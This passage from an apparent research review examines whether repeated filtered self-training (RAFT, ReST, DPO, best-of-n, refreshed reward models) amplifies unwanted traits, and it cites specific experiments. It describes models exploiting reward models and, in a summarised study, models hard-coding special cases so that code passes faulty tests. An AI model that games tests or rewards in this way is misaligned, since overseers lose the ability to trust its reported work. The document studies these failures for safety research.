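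Seven people also compared the finished models' answers to 100 prompts, without knowing which model wrote which. They preferred RAFT with K = 32 to PPO by 66 to 14, with 20 ties. They also preferred it to PPO with half the KL penalty by 44 to 32 and to RAFT with K = 8 by 40 to 24, but both of these margins could plausibly be due to chance in a sample of this size. Stronger selection in each round didn't make the answers visibly worse. But the raters didn't see answers from the starting model or any intermediate round, so their ratings can't show whether quality peaked before the learned reward did.

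Dong and colleagues also tried subtracting a penalty for divergence from the starting model before ranking the responses. This kept the model closer to its starting point, and the strongest penalty lowered the final learned reward from 2.14 to 2.03.

Their claim that monitoring the selected samples helps against reward hacking is untested. They suggest inspecting the selected responses when choosing how randomly to sample, because very random sampling can produce strange symbols. A reader can spot those symbols in a single response, but a slight preference for longer answers shows up only in averages.

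### ReST

In *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023) argue more explicitly for safety, saying that offline methods are "less prone to reward hacking" because they learn from a fixed dataset. However, ReST keeps its dataset fixed only between Grow steps. In each Grow step, the current model writes many translations of each source sentence, and these join the original human translations. In the Improve step, a reward model scores the whole dataset, and the language model trains on the translations that score above a threshold. Developers repeat the Improve step on the same dataset with rising thresholds, up to 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, and then run Grow again with the improved model.

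Raising the reward threshold on a fixed set of translations doesn't compound the effect of selection, because any translation that passes at 0.95 also passes at 0.9. The last Improve step therefore has the same ideal target as a single filter at the final threshold, and the earlier steps only make that target easier to reach. Compounding can begin with the second Grow step, when the improved model generates new translations.

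On German-to-English translation, the starting model's average learned reward was 70.9 out of 100. Training on the first batch of its own translations without filtering raised this to 71.9, and four Improve steps on the same batch raised it to 77.8. A second Grow step with further filtering raised it to 83.1. Selection therefore accounted for most of the gain beyond the one point from unfiltered self-training. The models also fell well short of fitting the filtered data exactly, because the final threshold in the four-step run was at least 0.95.

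PPO reached a learned reward of only 71.6 with a similar amount of data. It barely raised the reward, so it had little opportunity to exploit the reward model's errors, and this result is not evidence that ReST is less prone to exploitation. In other runs, PPO quickly learned to exploit two translation metrics, raising the scores while the translations got worse. ReST also raised both scores, but that doesn't show whether its translations improved.

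Human raters judged ReST's translations better than those of the supervised starting model, so at least part of the gain was real. But when Gulcehre and colleagues took the best of 200 translations from a model after three Improve steps, the learned reward reached its maximum and exceeded that of the human reference translations. Either the model translated better than the references or the reward model overrated its style, and we can't tell which from a score that is already at its maximum.

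Gulcehre and colleagues keep the human translations in the mixture to stop the model from diverging. This resembles the reference-data mixing that bounds repeated reweighting, but that bound requires the reference data's share of the training data to stay fixed. The Improve step applies the same threshold to the human translations as to the model outputs, so if the human translations score lower than the selected outputs, their share shrinks as the threshold rises.

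*Beyond Human Data* (2023) simplifies ReST for mathematics and programming, where an automatic check can mark each answer right or wrong. It derives the loop from expectation–maximisation, a statistical method that here alternates between weighting the model's samples by their chance of earning a high reward and fitting the model to the weighted samples. Because the pass-or-fail check does not get stricter between rounds, repeating the loop would not compound the selection if each fit were exact.

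### Retraining without selection

ReST's unfiltered step suggests that a model's own outputs do little by themselves. In theory, an exact fit to unlimited equally weighted samples returns the same model, and with few samples a trait's frequency drifts up or down by chance. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested this directly. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.)

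The researchers first fine-tuned a model on a few examples of a trait, such as flattery, misaligned advice, or a superstitious optimism they call "lucky". That model then answered open-ended questions, and they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the answers. The new model wrote the next batch of answers, and the cycle repeated. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100. A run counted as amplification if the score in any cycle from the fourth onwards was at least 15 points above that of the first trained model. Because one high score in any of many cycles is enough, this rule leans towards finding amplification, though it would miss a slow rise of a few points.

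Traits mostly persisted or faded. Superstitious optimism grew when Roe and colleagues planted it with 24 examples and used 30 or 40 new answers per cycle, but with 26 examples it fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle. They repeated the run where it grew ten times, using the same first model but new random seeds, and it never grew again. Flattery grew again in five of ten repeats. When they also retrained the first model, none of the cases they repeated showed amplification. With 250 or 1,000 new answers per cycle, a trait of mystical, effusive language stayed about level. In a variant where the models wrote free-form documents instead of answers, 12 of 270 runs amplified a trait, although those cases were easier to reproduce.

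Growth also tended to damage the model. One run reached nearly the maximum score for superstitious optimism, but its answers had become mostly repeated emojis, which developers would notice.

Roe and colleagues' results are good evidence against the idea that self-training alone turns a slight tendency into a strong one, at least at this scale. The datasets were small, and only 12 questions measured each trait. The results are weaker evidence about RAFT or ReST, because nothing in the study's training loops favoured the trait. Suppose 5% of a model's answers flatter the user, and an error in the reward model raises the odds of flattery by half in each round. With exact copying, flattery reaches about 75% after ten rounds. Without the error, it stays at 5% on average. It also stays at 5% on average if the error is present but imperfect copying removes a third of the odds each round. A trait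 therefore grows only if selection raises its odds by more than imperfect copying lowers them, and Roe and colleagues measured only the effect of copying.

In their DPO experiments, the preferred responses in each cycle came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original model, as if users always liked the newer model better. When training continued from the latest model, traits grew reliably over a wide range of settings, and some reached extreme levels. Coherence scores usually stayed fairly high, although sentences became much shorter. When each cycle restarted from the original model's parameters, traits grew only with a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and that growth stopped after the second cycle.

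Roe and colleagues conclude that repeatedly training the same parameters makes amplification likely. By that conclusion, RAFT and ReST are at higher risk because both continue training the current model. But DPO, unlike filtered fine-tuning, also lowers the probability of rejected responses. Roe and colleagues did not test supervised fine-tuning with selection, which would have separated the effect of lowering those probabilities from the effect of DPO's loss.

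### Traits that come with better answers

Selection can amplify an unwanted trait even when the reward model doesn't reward it. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model so that the word "AI" tended to appear in its better answers but not its worse ones, mainly when the prompt included the phrase "can you". GPT-4.1 ranked the model's responses for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings.

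The reward model learned to treat the word "AI" as a sign of quality. Given two answers with similar content, it scored the one containing "AI" higher 76.9% of the time. GPT-4.1, which supplied its training labels, chose the answer without the word in 79.4% of such pairs. Best-of-16 raised the share of answers containing "AI" from 20% to 60%, and PPO and DPO raised it to nearly 100%.

In a second model, where the link between the word and quality held for all prompts, the share rose from 45.4% with no selection to 81.6% with best-of-4 and 97.2% with best-of-16. A model that fit the selected samples exactly would reach the best-of-16 share after two rounds of best-of-4.

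The researchers then replaced the reward model with four others that had no connection to the experiment. All four scored answers without "AI" higher when the content was similar. Best-of-n still made the word more common, because the answers that contained it were better. When the researchers weakened the link between the word and answer quality, best-of-16 raised the share of answers containing "AI" from 11.0% to 33.2%. When they removed the link, the share didn't rise. This is not exploitation in the strict sense, since the reward model can score every answer correctly, but it matters for repeated selection because a more accurate reward model wouldn't prevent it. Hahm and colleagues created the link deliberately, and they leave open whether it arises in ordinary training.

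Filtering can pass on an unwanted tendency even when every label is right. The clearest case comes from a LessWrong post by ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout, *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025). They used simple programming problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. A program could pass every test only by treating the wrong case specially, which they counted as a hack. GPT-4o-mini wrote ten solutions to each problem under an instruction to pass the tests even if that required special cases, and it hacked 28% of the time. They selected solutions without hacks, filtered out any remaining hacks, and checked the results by hand, which left 146 examples.

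Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these examples but removed the instruction from the prompts. On new problems of the same kind, the trained model hacked more than the original. When they left the instruction in the training prompts, hacking fell.

The filter checked only the final program, but fine-tuning raised the probability of the whole response, including the reasoning before it. Half of the retained responses mentioned the tests in their reasoning, and 32% stated an intention to pass them. Without the instruction, the model reasoned this way unprompted, which sometimes led to a hack. A model that fit the 146 examples exactly would never hack on those problems, so the increase in hacking came entirely from generalisation.

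The same examples also raised hacking in GPT-4o but lowered it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which had hacked often from the start. In every model, hacking ended up higher than when the instruction stayed in. The effect may therefore level off if developers repeat the loop, but the post tested only one round. It also didn't test training on the programs without the reasoning, which would show whether the reasoning caused the increase. The researchers doubt that this mechanism explains hacking by today's leading models. It still matters for offline training because developers often generate responses with a carefully written prompt and then train without it, so that the model behaves as if the prompt were still there.

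### Refreshing the reward model

Developers can retrain the reward model on new comparisons of the current model's responses, as Meta did for Llama 2, its 2023 family of open chat models. The earlier rounds of training used rejection sampling, as RAFT does, and the later ones added PPO. Because the reward model changed along with the language model, Llama 2's progress can't show how repeated selection behaves against a fixed reward model.

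*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) used a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model to track the true reward separately from the learned reward. In each of four rounds, the current 410-million-parameter language model wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and the gold model labelled them. The researchers then trained a small reward model on the labels and ran PPO against it with a weak KL penalty. In most runs, PPO restarted from the original fine-tuned model each round.

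In the first round, the true reward collapsed below zero once the model had moved about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at such distances, and the gap between learned and true reward had narrowed. Most of the improvement came by the third round, and slight overoptimization remained after the fourth.

The gains came from newer comparisons as well as more of them. In the fourth round, a reward model trained only on comparisons from the latest 1,000 instructions did much better than the first reward model, which had the same amount of data. A reward model trained on comparisons from all rounds did better still.

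When PPO continued from the previous round's model instead of restarting, the average true reward didn't rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds, even with newer reward models. Starting each round from a blend of the previous model's parameters and its starting point did better, but still didn't match restarting. Wolf and colleagues conclude that an overoptimized model is hard to repair. Refreshing therefore worked best when each round discarded the previous round's language model and kept only its comparisons.

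Hahm and colleagues tried the same remedy on their planted trait. In each round, they used the best model so far to generate four responses to each of 2,560 new prompts, and added GPT-4.1's rankings of these responses to the earlier data. They then trained a new reward model and ran reinforcement learning again from the initial model. In the second and third rounds, the share of answers containing the word "AI" rose towards 100%, much as in the first. It rose more slowly in the fourth round and stayed much lower in the fifth, but the quality of the answers also improved more slowly.

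The delay occurred because nearly every response in the new comparisons contained the word. A reward model learns to favour a trait when the winning response has it and the losing one doesn't, and the new pairs rarely differed in this way. Refreshing the reward model corrects an error only if the new comparisons contradict it. Here, the new pairs diluted the old ones that favoured the word, which weakened the evidence for rewarding it but added none for penalising it.

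Both experiments used reinforcement learning within each round, so neither directly tests the combination of refreshing and reward weighting. There is reason to expect the combination to be safer than PPO against errors on unfamiliar responses. Wolf and colleagues' PPO runs could move the language model hundreds of nats between one set of comparisons and the next. An exact round of best-of-4 moves it at most 0.64 nats and makes no response more than four times as common. If each refresh compares responses from the current model, the χ² bound applies in every round, and the average reward error can no more than double before the next refresh.

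Wolf and colleagues' restarts also have an equivalent in reward-weighted training. Developers would have to start each round from the original parameters, sample from the original model again, and weight those responses with the refreshed reward model. Restarting the parameters isn't enough if the responses still come from the latest model, because those responses already reflect earlier selection. With responses from the original model, selection would not accumulate across rounds, and only the improved reward model would carry over.

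Neither measure would remove a trait that is correlated with better answers. Best-of-n alone amplified the word "AI", and reward weighting would do so for the same reason. Weighting might also delay the correction, since the word was suppressed in the fifth round only after nearly all the sampled responses contained it, and mild selection takes more rounds to reach that level.
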